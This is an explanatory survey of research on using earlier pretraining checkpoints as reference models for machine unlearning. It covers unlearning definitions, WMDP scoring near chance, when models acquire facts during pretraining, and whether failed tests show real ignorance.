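# Earlier checkpoints as a reference for what a language model should not know

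## What does it mean to use an earlier checkpoint as a reference for ignorance?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of these weights, called checkpoints, during training. An early checkpoint has trained on less text than the finished model, so it should know less. Several research groups have proposed using one as a reference for ignorance, meaning an example of how the same model behaves without a particular piece of knowledge. This is usually knowledge that the developer would rather the model did not have, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, or laboratory methods that would help someone build a biological weapon.

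### Training stages and why developers save checkpoints

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The model processes a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Shorter stages follow. For example, the Allen Institute for AI published the whole recipe for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include many long documents. Other developers call the middle stage annealing, a short final stretch of pretraining on selected data during which the learning rate (the size of each weight update) falls. The last stage,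 post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

Checkpoints exist mainly because large training runs often fail. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on the performance of such runs. After a failure, the training software reloads the latest checkpoint and continues, so the cluster loses only the work done since the last save. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.98 hours over 23 abnormal terminations for a 504-GPU run that saved every 2.2 hours in one of its stages. Developers also keep checkpoints for experiments, as *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) points out.

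Recovery from a crash needs only the newest checkpoint or two, so a developer has to decide to keep an archive reaching back to the start of training. The storage required depends on what each checkpoint contains. A full checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training procedure uses to compute its next update. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which the developers saved a weights-only checkpoint every 1,000 steps, each taking an eighth of the memory of a full one. Weights alone are enough for testing an old checkpoint or comparing it with the final model. Training can also resume from them, but the optimizer then has to start from default values.

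### Unlearning and the retrained model

Most proposals to use old checkpoints in this way come from machine unlearning, which tries to remove something a model learned in training. Much of the early work responded to privacy law. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, a person can demand that their data be erased, sometimes after a model has already trained on it. In unlearning, the forget set is the training documents or facts whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the training data whose influence should remain.

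Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the strict definition. Write D for the whole training set and F for the forget set, so that D∖F (everything in D except F) is the retain set. A retrained model is one that the developer trains from the start on D∖F. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe yields slightly different weights each time, and the definition has to compare probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the unlearned model has the same distribution as the retrained model. This is rarely attainable at scale, and most work settles for an approximate version:

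Dist(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ τ

Here τ is a tolerance, and the distance may concern either the weights or the behaviour.

This definition makes a reference necessary because a lower score on questions about the forget set isn't always better. A retrained model may still get some of those questions right or partly right, and a model that refuses all of them can score zero while behaving nothing like a model that never saw the data. Rezaei and colleagues add that a refusal can be a clue that the subject was in a forget set.

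A model retrained without the forget set can still answer questions about it because other documents teach the same things. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with shapes. If a few circles are removed from a training set that contains many, a retrained model still classifies circles correctly, but if one of only a handful of stars is removed, it may no longer recognise that star. Removing the influence of particular documents is therefore a different task from removing knowledge of a subject. The ideal for the second task is a model that never trained on any example of the subject, including any the developer failed to list.

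Researchers use the term "unlearning" inconsistently. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of documents "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of subjects. Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of documents and use other terms for everything else. Rezaei and colleagues distinguish data-level from concept-level unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also separates removing the influence of data from merely suppressing outputs.

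The choice of checkpoint depends on whether the aim is to remove certain documents or a subject. For documents, a checkpoint from before the model first trained on them is suitable, even if the model had already learned some of the facts elsewhere. For a subject, the checkpoint has to predate anything the model learned about it from any source. With ordinary web text, that point may come very early in training or be impossible to locate.

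For documents, a model retrained without them would show what ignorance of them looks like, but producing it requires a full training run. Ettinger and colleagues put the run for their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 of those days. A developer who retrained for every deletion request would pay roughly this much each time, and the largest models have far more than 32 billion parameters.

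An early checkpoint, by contrast, requires no extra training if the developer has kept it. It has the same architecture as the final model, so researchers can compare the two layer by layer. The final weights are the checkpoint's weights plus the effect of all later training, a relation that a separately trained model of the same size lacks. In the documentation for its *unlearn* code, the research group EleutherAI calls an early checkpoint of the same model "deeply ignorant and trivially available". The availability is hard to dispute if the developer kept the checkpoint, but the claim that it is deeply ignorant needs evidence.

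### Three uses of an old checkpoint

One use of an earlier checkpoint is as a target for unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) trains the current model to match the output probabilities of a checkpoint from before it acquired the knowledge when the text is from the forget set, and its own probabilities from before unlearning began when the text is from the retain set. EleutherAI works with activations (the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing text), and its reference is the latest checkpoint that scores near random on the material to be forgotten. Model State Arithmetic, by Rezaei and colleagues, uses an old checkpoint to estimate how the forget set changed the weights and then subtracts that change.

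An early checkpoint can also be a baseline for evaluation. Researchers give the same test to the early checkpoint and the final model, and attribute the difference in scores to the training in between. By comparing checkpoints, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, found that in their models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the task's terms occurred in the training text only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. For a dangerous capability, researchers hope the early score would show how many points a model can earn without the knowledge the test is meant to detect.

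The remaining use is rollback, in which the developer restores a checkpoint from before the problem began and continues training on better data. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives an example, though its model is of physical machinery rather than language. An attacker poisons the data during certain epochs (passes through the training set). The developer then reloads the checkpoint from the epoch just before the attack and replays the poisoned epochs with clean data, which gives weights equivalent to those that training would have produced without the attack. The computation required grows with the number of epochs to replay. Unlike the other uses, which employ the old checkpoint only for comparison, rollback makes it the starting point of the new model.

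Rezaei and colleagues argue against simply deploying the old checkpoint because a model gains considerable knowledge and ability during training, and unlearning is supposed to keep all of it except the target. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* compared plain rollback, with no further training, to other methods and found that it destroyed the knowledge that was supposed to survive. A pretraining checkpoint also lacks everything that post-training adds. EleutherAI warns users of its *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model, which never had post-training, that such models often fall into repetition and do not follow instructions.

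### What a good reference has to satisfy

An ignorance baseline is a model that researchers treat as lacking the target knowledge. They compare another model with it, or change the other model to be more like it. An early checkpoint must meet three conditions to be a valid ignorance baseline.

1. It lacks the target knowledge. If it does not, unlearning toward it leaves some of the knowledge in place, and an evaluation against it understates what the final model knows.
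2. It can be compared with the final model. A shared architecture helps, but the two must also be able to take the same test, and a comparison of activations needs some way to match the internal workings of one to those of the other.
3. It differs from the final model in little else. Otherwise a gap in scores may reflect weaker reading or reasoning, and unlearning toward the checkpoint may pull those abilities down along with the target.

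The first and third conditions are in tension. Using an earlier checkpoint makes ignorance more likely, but the checkpoint also lacks more of the finished model's other knowledge and abilities. The extreme case is the checkpoint that Biderman and colleagues saved at initialization, before any training. Its weights are random, so it has no knowledge of virology or even English, and comparing it with the finished model would reveal nothing about virology in particular.

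Even a slightly earlier checkpoint can differ from the later model in abilities unrelated to the knowledge in question. EleutherAI reports scores for one model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining and again after a further 50 billion tokens of annealing. The model's score on a test of biological knowledge with possible weapons uses rose from 38.3% to 43.0%. Its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 63.0% to 47.1%. LAMBADA has no connection to biology, yet the change was more than three times as large.

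### WMDP and chance accuracy

The biology test in that comparison is part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which much of the research on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses. The published version, described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material so that the benchmark would not reveal the material itself. Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps of building a weapon. Yoon and colleagues add that WMDP does not correspond to any defined set of training documents. It therefore measures whether a capability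 has gone down, with no particular retrained model to compare against.

Each question has four options, so chance accuracy, the average score from random guessing, is 25%. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly at the others, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 43% corresponds to knowing about 24% of the answers. The formula is crude because it ignores partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two options. Scores are also subject to sampling noise. On the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, the biology part, a pure guesser would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time.

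A bigger problem is that a model without the knowledge can score well above 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They had trained their own models only until they reached 50% on the public benchmark, four points above a rule that requires no biology. To get around this, they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone and kept 868. They also built a 1,076-question version that presents each answer separately and bases the score on how much probability the model assigns to each. The 38.3% and 43.0% above come from the set of 868. A checkpoint that scores 40% on the full WMDP-Bio might have learned some virology, or that correct answers tend to be long.

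### Which model families release their checkpoints

Research on these questions outside the large companies depends on developers publishing intermediate checkpoints as well as finished models. Pythia, from EleutherAI and collaborators, was built for this kind of research. It has 16 models, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints: one at initialization, ten within the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps after that. All the models saw their data in a fixed order, and Biderman and colleagues supply a tool that reconstructs every batch, so researchers can check whether a given document came before or after a given checkpoint.

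The Allen Institute's first release, *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and also came with tools for inspecting the data at each step. For Olmo 3, the institute released the final model of every stage and all intermediate checkpoints, so the series continues past pretraining.

The Deep Ignorance suite, by EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is designed around dangerous knowledge. It has 18 models of 6.9 billion parameters, with 101 checkpoints for the pretraining stage and 11 for annealing. One baseline model trained on all the data, while most of the others trained on data that the developers had screened to remove text on dual-use biology. The training setup is otherwise identical, and most of the models have intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can compare an early checkpoint of the unfiltered model with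 a model that never trained on the removed text.

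## When does a model pick up a fact or an ability during pretraining?

An early checkpoint works as an ignorance baseline only if it comes from before the model learned the target knowledge, so a developer has to know when that happened. Learning a fact involves three events that can happen far apart. Exposure is when the model first trains on text containing the knowledge. Acquisition is when the weights hold it, whether or not the model can answer questions with it. Expression is when the model gives the knowledge in answer to a test. Training records can show when exposure happened if someone can find the relevant documents, and a test score shows expression. Researchers have to infer acquisition, usually from tests more sensitive than a plain question.

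The choice of test can greatly change when a model appears to have learned a fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrased sentences for each fact and fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on them. After every pass through the data, they asked each model to produce the answer and, separately, to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. Models from all four families learned to judge answers before they could produce them. For part of the training, they judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers, and this gap was not visible in the training loss. The timings do not apply to pretraining, because the models were fine-tuned on a few sentences. The order may well apply, since the researchers found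 the same pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about old share prices and basketball scores. A developer who only asks questions that require the model to produce the answer will therefore probably date a fact too late.

### Why shuffled data put exposure near the start

Developers usually shuffle their pretraining text, so each batch is roughly a random sample of the whole collection. Suppose a fraction p of the documents are hazardous. The chance that the first n documents include none of them is

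(1 − p)ⁿ

With one hazardous document in 1,000, this is about 37% after 1,000 documents and about 0.005% after 10,000.

Ten thousand documents is a very small amount of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 409,935,485 documents in 119,209 steps, or about 3,440 per step, so 10,000 documents take about three steps. Their blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of its 6,178 terms, and it flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or around 290 per step. They made the list over-inclusive on purpose, but even if only one flagged document in a hundred mattered, each step would include about three of them.

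When training data is shuffled, an earlier checkpoint may be a usable reference for removing a few documents, but it is unlikely to be one for removing a whole subject. If k relevant documents lie at random positions in a run, the chance that all of them come after the first fraction f of it is (1 − f)ᵏ, and the earliest appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. A single document has an even chance of falling in the second half, so a developer who has to remove one person's medical record may well have a usable checkpoint. With 20 relevant documents, a checkpoint one-tenth of the way through has a 12% chance of preceding them all. With 100, the chance is about 0.003%, and the earliest appears on average 1% of the way through. In O'Brien and colleagues' run, that would be after 5 billion of 500 billion tokens, when the model would still be too weak to be of much use as a comparison.

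All this assumes the developer knows which documents are relevant. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) show that a search by name can miss many relevant passages. They annotated English Wikipedia with the people, places and things that each passage mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. For 66% to 80% of 1,000 test entities, a search using these annotations found more correct passages than a search for the name. Adding aliases to the name search made it worse, and the precision of one such search fell to 27% as the list of results grew. Laboratory methods also go by several names, and a search that misses the earliest mention will date the model's first exposure too late.

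### Knowledge that enters in a late stage

A model's exposure to a source is easier to date when the source is added only near the end of training. O'Brien and colleagues trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a 50-billion-token annealing mix that included 11.45 billion tokens from a collection of academic papers. The last checkpoint before annealing had therefore not been trained on that collection.

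Before annealing began, the unfiltered model had already trained on about 34.5 million documents that the blocklist would flag, compared with about 8.3 million in the annealing mix. A checkpoint from just before annealing therefore comes after the model's first exposure to biology. A late stage gives a clean cutoff only for knowledge with no earlier source, such as events after the date of the web crawl, a company's private files, or facts that researchers made up.

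### How repeated exposure adds up

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), described in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took checkpoints of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They resumed pretraining on the original data, but replaced a small part of some batches with passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some runs included each of the 120 passages ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase, and other runs included each passage once.

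The researchers then gave the model 1,800 unfinished sentences and recorded the log probability it assigned to the right ending, which rises toward zero as the probability rises toward one. Some sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several statements.

Each encounter with a passage raised the log probability within a few dozen steps. It then sank again, though not all the way, so repeated encounters added up. The sinking followed a regular curve. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, then

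R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂/t₁)

The model forgets as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the forgetting rate, a, was between 0.14 and 0.26, and the model usually forgot faster after word-for-word repetition than after paraphrases.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained about as much from each encounter with a fact at 170 billion tokens as at 1.5 trillion, so slower learning probably does not help explain why early checkpoints know less, at least from that point on. Chang and colleagues did not study the very first stages of training, and their smaller model behaved erratically at its earliest checkpoint. They also propose a "learnability threshold", below which a fact recurs so seldom that the model loses each gain before the next encounter and never learns the fact, however long it trains. This would explain why models are poor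 at obscure facts, but it is extrapolated from the forgetting curves. If it is right, a model could encounter a rare hazardous fact in training without ever learning it.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, ran a similar experiment with real documents and larger models. They picked 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that appeared after the cutoff date of OLMo-2's training data, and injected them over 100 consecutive steps into OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some models received only the documents, some received only "auxiliary views" (the same content rewritten as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer threads), and some received both. Every condition used the same number of tokens about the documents. The results below come from the 7-billion-parameter model, in the setup closest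 to ordinary pretraining.

| Text injected | Log probability of the right answer | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Original documents | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

The model that never trained on the originals did best on multiple-choice questions about them. A checkpoint from before a dangerous paper entered training may therefore still contain much of the paper's content, if the model had already trained on blog posts and textbook chapters that explain it. Which model learned most also depends on which of the two measures is used.

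### Learning and forgetting over a whole run

Injection experiments follow a fact for a few thousand steps at most, but Gottesman and colleagues followed facts over a complete run. Their suite has 12 models, one for each combination of three sizes (170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters) and four training lengths (one, two, four and six passes through Wikipedia). They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 110 per pass and about 4,000 in all. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about facts that range from famous to obscure. They counted a fact as learned if the model got it wrong at the start of an interval and right at the end, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the passages in the interval that mentioned both the subject and the answer.

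The model learned more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, and it also forgot more of them. It learned 8% of the facts that occurred in only 1 to 10 passages and forgot 5.2% of those that occurred in more than 1,000. It began learning facts in the first 20,000 steps and learned the most in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. The timing depended on the kind of fact. Learning about people's religion peaked between steps 60,000 and 80,000, while learning about which country something belongs to peaked between 80,000 and 100,000.

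These small models answer only about 7% of PopQA correctly. "Forgotten" here means only that the model answered wrongly, so some of the turnover may come from weakly held facts that the model gets right only some of the time. Consistent with this, the same study found that the more often an answer had flipped between right and wrong during training, the more easily a contrary statement in the prompt could override it.

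A rising benchmark score hides this turnover. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) calculates the change in accuracy as the share of questions newly right minus the share newly wrong, so a gain of two points between checkpoints could be ten points learned and eight lost. A model can also forget more than it learns. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 100 passes on one set of documents. Its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while its prediction error on the text fell and levelled off. Normal pretraining repeats data far less, but this is another case in which the loss curve is a poor guide to what the model can recall.

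How often a fact occurs in the training data seems to be the best single predictor of when a model learns it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B's factual recall in many languages over pretraining and attributed most of the improvement to fact frequency. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) reports recall as a function of how many times a fact has appeared in training, rather than trying to find a single moment of acquisition. One reason is that a model can often infer or guess an answer from related facts, even if the fact itself never appeared in training.

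### Knowledge that varies across years of web text

Counting mentions is difficult when the same knowledge can appear in many wordings. In October 2026, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, tried a measure that does without counting. They used eight models with 4 billion parameters, identical in design, each trained on web pages collected in a single year from 2017 to 2024. For each of 16,239 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, they computed the negative log-likelihood (how surprising the text is to a model) of the question and its correct answer under all eight. Their temporal variability score is

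standard deviation across the years ÷ mean across the years

A high score means the models from different years disagree about the item, perhaps because web coverage of the topic varied a lot from year to year.

They sorted the questions into thirds by this score and followed each third through the checkpoints of six other models: two Pythia, two OLMo, one TinyLlama and one SmolLM3. The checkpoints ranged from 0.54 billion to 11.1 trillion training tokens. Accuracy was scaled so that guessing scores 0 and answering everything correctly scores 100. At the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, the steady questions led the variable ones by only 0.8 points. By the end of training, the variable questions led in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 7.3 points on average.

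Much of that lead reflects how difficult the items are. It shrank to 3.7 points once Su and colleagues controlled for how likely the text was on average, and to 1.4 once they also controlled for how well the yearly models told right answers from wrong ones. With only the first control, the lead was still 6.9 points on ARC and MMLU, the two sets of tests that depend most on knowledge. Each model had only one training run, and the difference in late growth was not statistically significant when they averaged by model family. The study is decent evidence that different kinds of item improve at different times, but weaker evidence that variability across years is the cause.

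Su and colleagues also ran a side analysis that is more useful for choosing a checkpoint. They counted how often the answers occurred in a sample of OLMo-7B's training text. Late in training, the model improved most on items with rare answers, and rarity predicted these gains much better than the variability score did. Specialist laboratory knowledge is presumably rare in web text, so models may learn much of it late. That would favour early checkpoints, but the study's benchmarks cover school science, common sense and general academic knowledge, and nobody has shown the same for hazardous biology.

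### How a gradual gain can look like a sudden jump

Several of these studies measured probabilities, which can rise gradually, whereas most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong. Suppose a model always gives its most probable answer, and the probability of the right answer doubles from each checkpoint to the next. When the model answers freely, its most probable wrong answer stays at 20%, so the right answer has to exceed 20% before the model gives it. The multiple-choice version leaves out that wrong answer, and the most probable wrong option has 3%, so the right answer only has to exceed 3%.

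| Checkpoint | Probability of the right answer | Log probability | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −4.61 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 2% | −3.91 | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | 4% | −3.22 | right | wrong |
| 4 | 8% | −2.53 | right | wrong |
| 5 | 16% | −1.83 | right | wrong |
| 6 | 32% | −1.14 | right | right |

The model appears to learn the fact between checkpoints 5 and 6 when tested with free answers, but between checkpoints 2 and 3 when tested with multiple choice. Nothing unusual happens inside the model at either point, and the log probability of the correct answer rises by the same 0.69 from each checkpoint to the next.

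Lee and colleagues' results show the same thing with real documents. On a typical question, the log probability of the right answer rose from −16.30 (about 1 in 12 million) to −9.56 (about 1 in 14,000). That made the answer about 850 times more likely, but a model would still almost never write it unprompted. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by six points. Chang and colleagues suggest that models generally start to produce facts this way, as small gains add up until the right answer is probable enough to appear in the output. They did not test generated answers, so this part is still a hypothesis.

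Averaging over many questions can hide sudden changes in the answers to individual ones. The benchmark score climbs smoothly if facts cross the threshold at different times, and jumps if many cross together. Changes in measured abilities are hard to interpret for the same reason. Biderman and colleagues saw a link between accuracy and term frequency appear midway through the training of the larger Pythia models. Since accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, this could be a real change in how those models work or just the point at which enough answers crossed the threshold.

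The rank a model gives the right answer can show learning before the model passes a test. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) take sentences from research papers, cut them off before a technical term, and record where that term ranks in the model's list of likely next words. In one biology item, about disease spread in highly coupled populations, the missing word is "metapopulation". If the right word moved from 5,000th place to 50th between two checkpoints, its rank would show most of the learning, which a pass-or-fail test would miss. They use the method to track OLMo-2 through pretraining. The method builds a test from any collection of documents, so researchers could apply it to hazardous ones too.

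### No published series for hazardous knowledge

None of these studies tested hazardous knowledge, and no one appears to have published WMDP scores, or anything similar, for successive checkpoints during pretraining. This is a serious gap because EleutherAI's rule of using the latest checkpoint that scores near random depends on such scores, and EleutherAI's documentation does not give them.

The closest available figures are O'Brien and colleagues' scores for their unfiltered model on the harder WMDP-Bio questions, 38.3% before annealing and 43.0% after. The increase is hard to interpret because the annealing mix included 8.43 billion tokens of instruction-style exercises, a kind of material the developers added to familiarize the models with the format of the tests. Some of the 4.7-point gain may therefore come from better expression of biology the model had already learned.

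Nothing shows whether the model's score rose steadily from chance to 38.3% or stayed flat for most of the run and then climbed. EleutherAI lets users load each intermediate checkpoint by its step number, so anyone could find out by putting 868 questions to 112 saved models. Recording the log probability of each answer along with the score would add little work and give much more information.

### Choosing a cutoff

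A model learns the facts in a subject at different times. It will learn early what viruses are and how they spread, because so many documents explain this, but it may learn the details of one laboratory technique late or never. Taking the latest checkpoint that scores near random would make sense only if the model learned the whole subject at once.

A checkpoint can score near chance on a subject even if it has already learned some of the facts. On 868 four-option questions, random guessing would score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of attempts. A checkpoint that knew 26 of the answers and guessed the rest would average about 27%, which is within that range. If those were the facts a developer most wanted to remove, unlearning toward this checkpoint would leave them in place. An earlier checkpoint may know fewer of them but would also have less general ability, so any single cutoff for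 a whole subject is a compromise, which the developer can judge only by looking at individual questions.

A model that answers a question wrongly at the cutoff may have answered it correctly 20,000 steps earlier and then forgotten the fact. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts and then on unrelated ones. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off much higher. A developer should therefore also test checkpoints from before the cutoff, and assume that any fact the model once recalled reliably may still be in the weights.

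## Does a checkpoint that fails a test lack the knowledge or only fail to express it?

A checkpoint that answers a question wrongly may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but fail to express it. The difference matters most for unlearning. If researchers change a model to resemble a checkpoint that has hazardous knowledge but doesn't express it, the changed model may also retain the knowledge without expressing it, and someone could recover it by fine-tuning.

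### What a score near chance can rule out

On the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, the standard error of a guesser's score is 1.2 percentage points, so a score two standard errors above chance is 27.4%. A model with a true accuracy of 27.4% knows about 3% of the answers, or 41 questions. About half the time, a developer who treated every score up to 27.4% as "near random" would accept such a model as ignorant. If a checkpoint scored exactly 27.4%, its true accuracy could be two standard errors higher, and it would then know 83 answers.

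A chance score rules out broad knowledge that the model can express in this format. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78.1% and 86.4% for four open models on the same questions, with margins of about two points, which is far above what guessing would produce. But 41 questions could cover a whole family of viruses or one laboratory method.

The calculation also assumes that an ignorant model spreads its guesses evenly, but a weak model may prefer one letter. That preference can skew the score unless the right answers are spread evenly too. *RippleBench* (2025) extends WMDP-Bio with 352,961 machine-written questions. The right answer is C for 44.1% of them and D for 8.1%, so a model would score well above chance by always answering C and well below it by always answering D. Researchers can remove the problem by asking each question four times with the right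 answer in a different position each time, so that always choosing the same letter scores exactly 25%.

### When the form of the question gets in the way

To answer a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a model must find the right answer and connect it with its letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, contrasts this with the "cloze" form, which leaves the options out of the prompt and scores the probability of each answer's text. One of O'Brien and colleagues' versions of WMDP-Bio uses the cloze form. Smaller base models need the cloze form to show what they know, while stronger ones do better with letters. On a set of school science questions, published scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 range from 60.2% in the cloze form to 79.3% with letters.

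An early checkpoint is a weak model, so its score on lettered questions may stay at 25% for a long time only because it cannot yet use the letters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute tests its base models with and without lettered options and keeps the better score. The same policy is sensible for a supposedly ignorant checkpoint, since the aim is to find any sign of knowledge. Keeping the better score raises the score expected from pure guessing by up to about 0.7 points on WMDP-Bio.

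Cloze scoring can also hide knowledge when it uses raw probabilities. Longer answers have lower probabilities, so the model tends to pick short ones. Gu and colleagues list several corrections for this. The longest answer on WMDP-Bio is right 46% of the time, so a model that always avoided it and guessed among the other three would average 18%. If the model knew 109 of the answers and guessed the rest this way, it would score 25%, which is the expected score for a model that knows nothing.

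Even the strongest models fail to express much of the knowledge they hold. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the article's text leading up to it, which resembles the conditions of pretraining. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction ("Which band played its first gig at this club?" and "At which club did this band play its first gig?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning before they answered. They also did worse on questions that reversed the order in the source text, although in multiple choice they recognised the right answers to those questions as well as they did for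 questions in the original order.

These percentages do not apply to an early checkpoint, because smaller models in the study had failed to encode many more of the facts. The method applies better. A pretraining checkpoint has only been trained to continue text, so giving it the opening of a real document, cut off just before the fact, is a fairer test than asking it a question. The model may be able to guess the answer from the surrounding text, so Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that could not be guessed this way.

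### Facts that appear in one kind of question and not another

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a fact becomes available in different kinds of question at the same checkpoint. They used 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, 100 of them from pretraining, and 230 simple facts, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. Each fact appeared in six forms:

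- finishing a sentence
- filling in a blank
- answering an open question
- choosing the right option
- choosing the wrong option
- judging whether a statement is true

If the model drew on a single store of facts, any fact it could retrieve in one form should also be retrievable in every other form it had already mastered. A form counted as mastered once the model could retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in it. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this prediction, the model could not retrieve the fact in the second form by the expected checkpoint. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

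Some of these failures may come from the cutoff. A fact counted as retrieved only if the probability of the right answer, adjusted for chance, averaged above 0.6, so a weakly held fact could score just above 0.6 in one form and just below it in another. Moving the cutoff to 0.4 or 0.8 barely changed the result for the smaller model, but at 0.8 the larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5%. A separate analysis of log probabilities, which needs no cutoff, also rejected the single-store hypothesis at every checkpoint. The effect grew during training, so it may be weaker in the early checkpoints that researchers would want as references.

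The order in which the forms appear helps in choosing a test. When the model could first pick out a fact among options or judge it true, the fact was available on time in most other forms in only 3% to 42% of cases, depending on the pair of forms. When the model could first produce the fact, the range was 40% to 90%. Choosing among options apparently takes less knowledge than producing an answer, which fits Davidson and colleagues' findings with invented facts. Failing a multiple-choice question is therefore better evidence of ignorance than failing an open one, provided the model can handle the format. That evidence is still far from conclusive, because even facts the model could produce were often unavailable in other forms. A checkpoint could score at chance on WMDP and still correctly complete sentences that state some of the same facts.

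All 230 facts are well known, and the researchers kept only those that the finished model could retrieve. Rare technical facts might behave differently.

### Improvement that only fine-tuning reveals

Elicitation is any attempt to make a model show what it already knows. Prompting is one form, and fine-tuning is a stronger one. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and compared each checkpoint's scores before and after. They used 6,000 training examples for each task and put four worked examples in every test prompt.

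On some tasks, such as choosing a sensible ending for a short story, the untuned model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off, and fine-tuning added nothing at any checkpoint. On others, the untuned score stayed flat throughout pretraining. One of these was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Fine-tuning raised the MNLI score at every checkpoint, and the gain grew until about step 424,000.

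Before fine-tuning, the first and last checkpoints scored about equally badly on MNLI, but fine-tuning on the same 6,000 examples raised the last one's score further. The last checkpoint may already have had the skill, or it may just have read English better and so learned more from each example. The checkpoint results also come from a single small model. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints at about the same time to predict when an ability would emerge.

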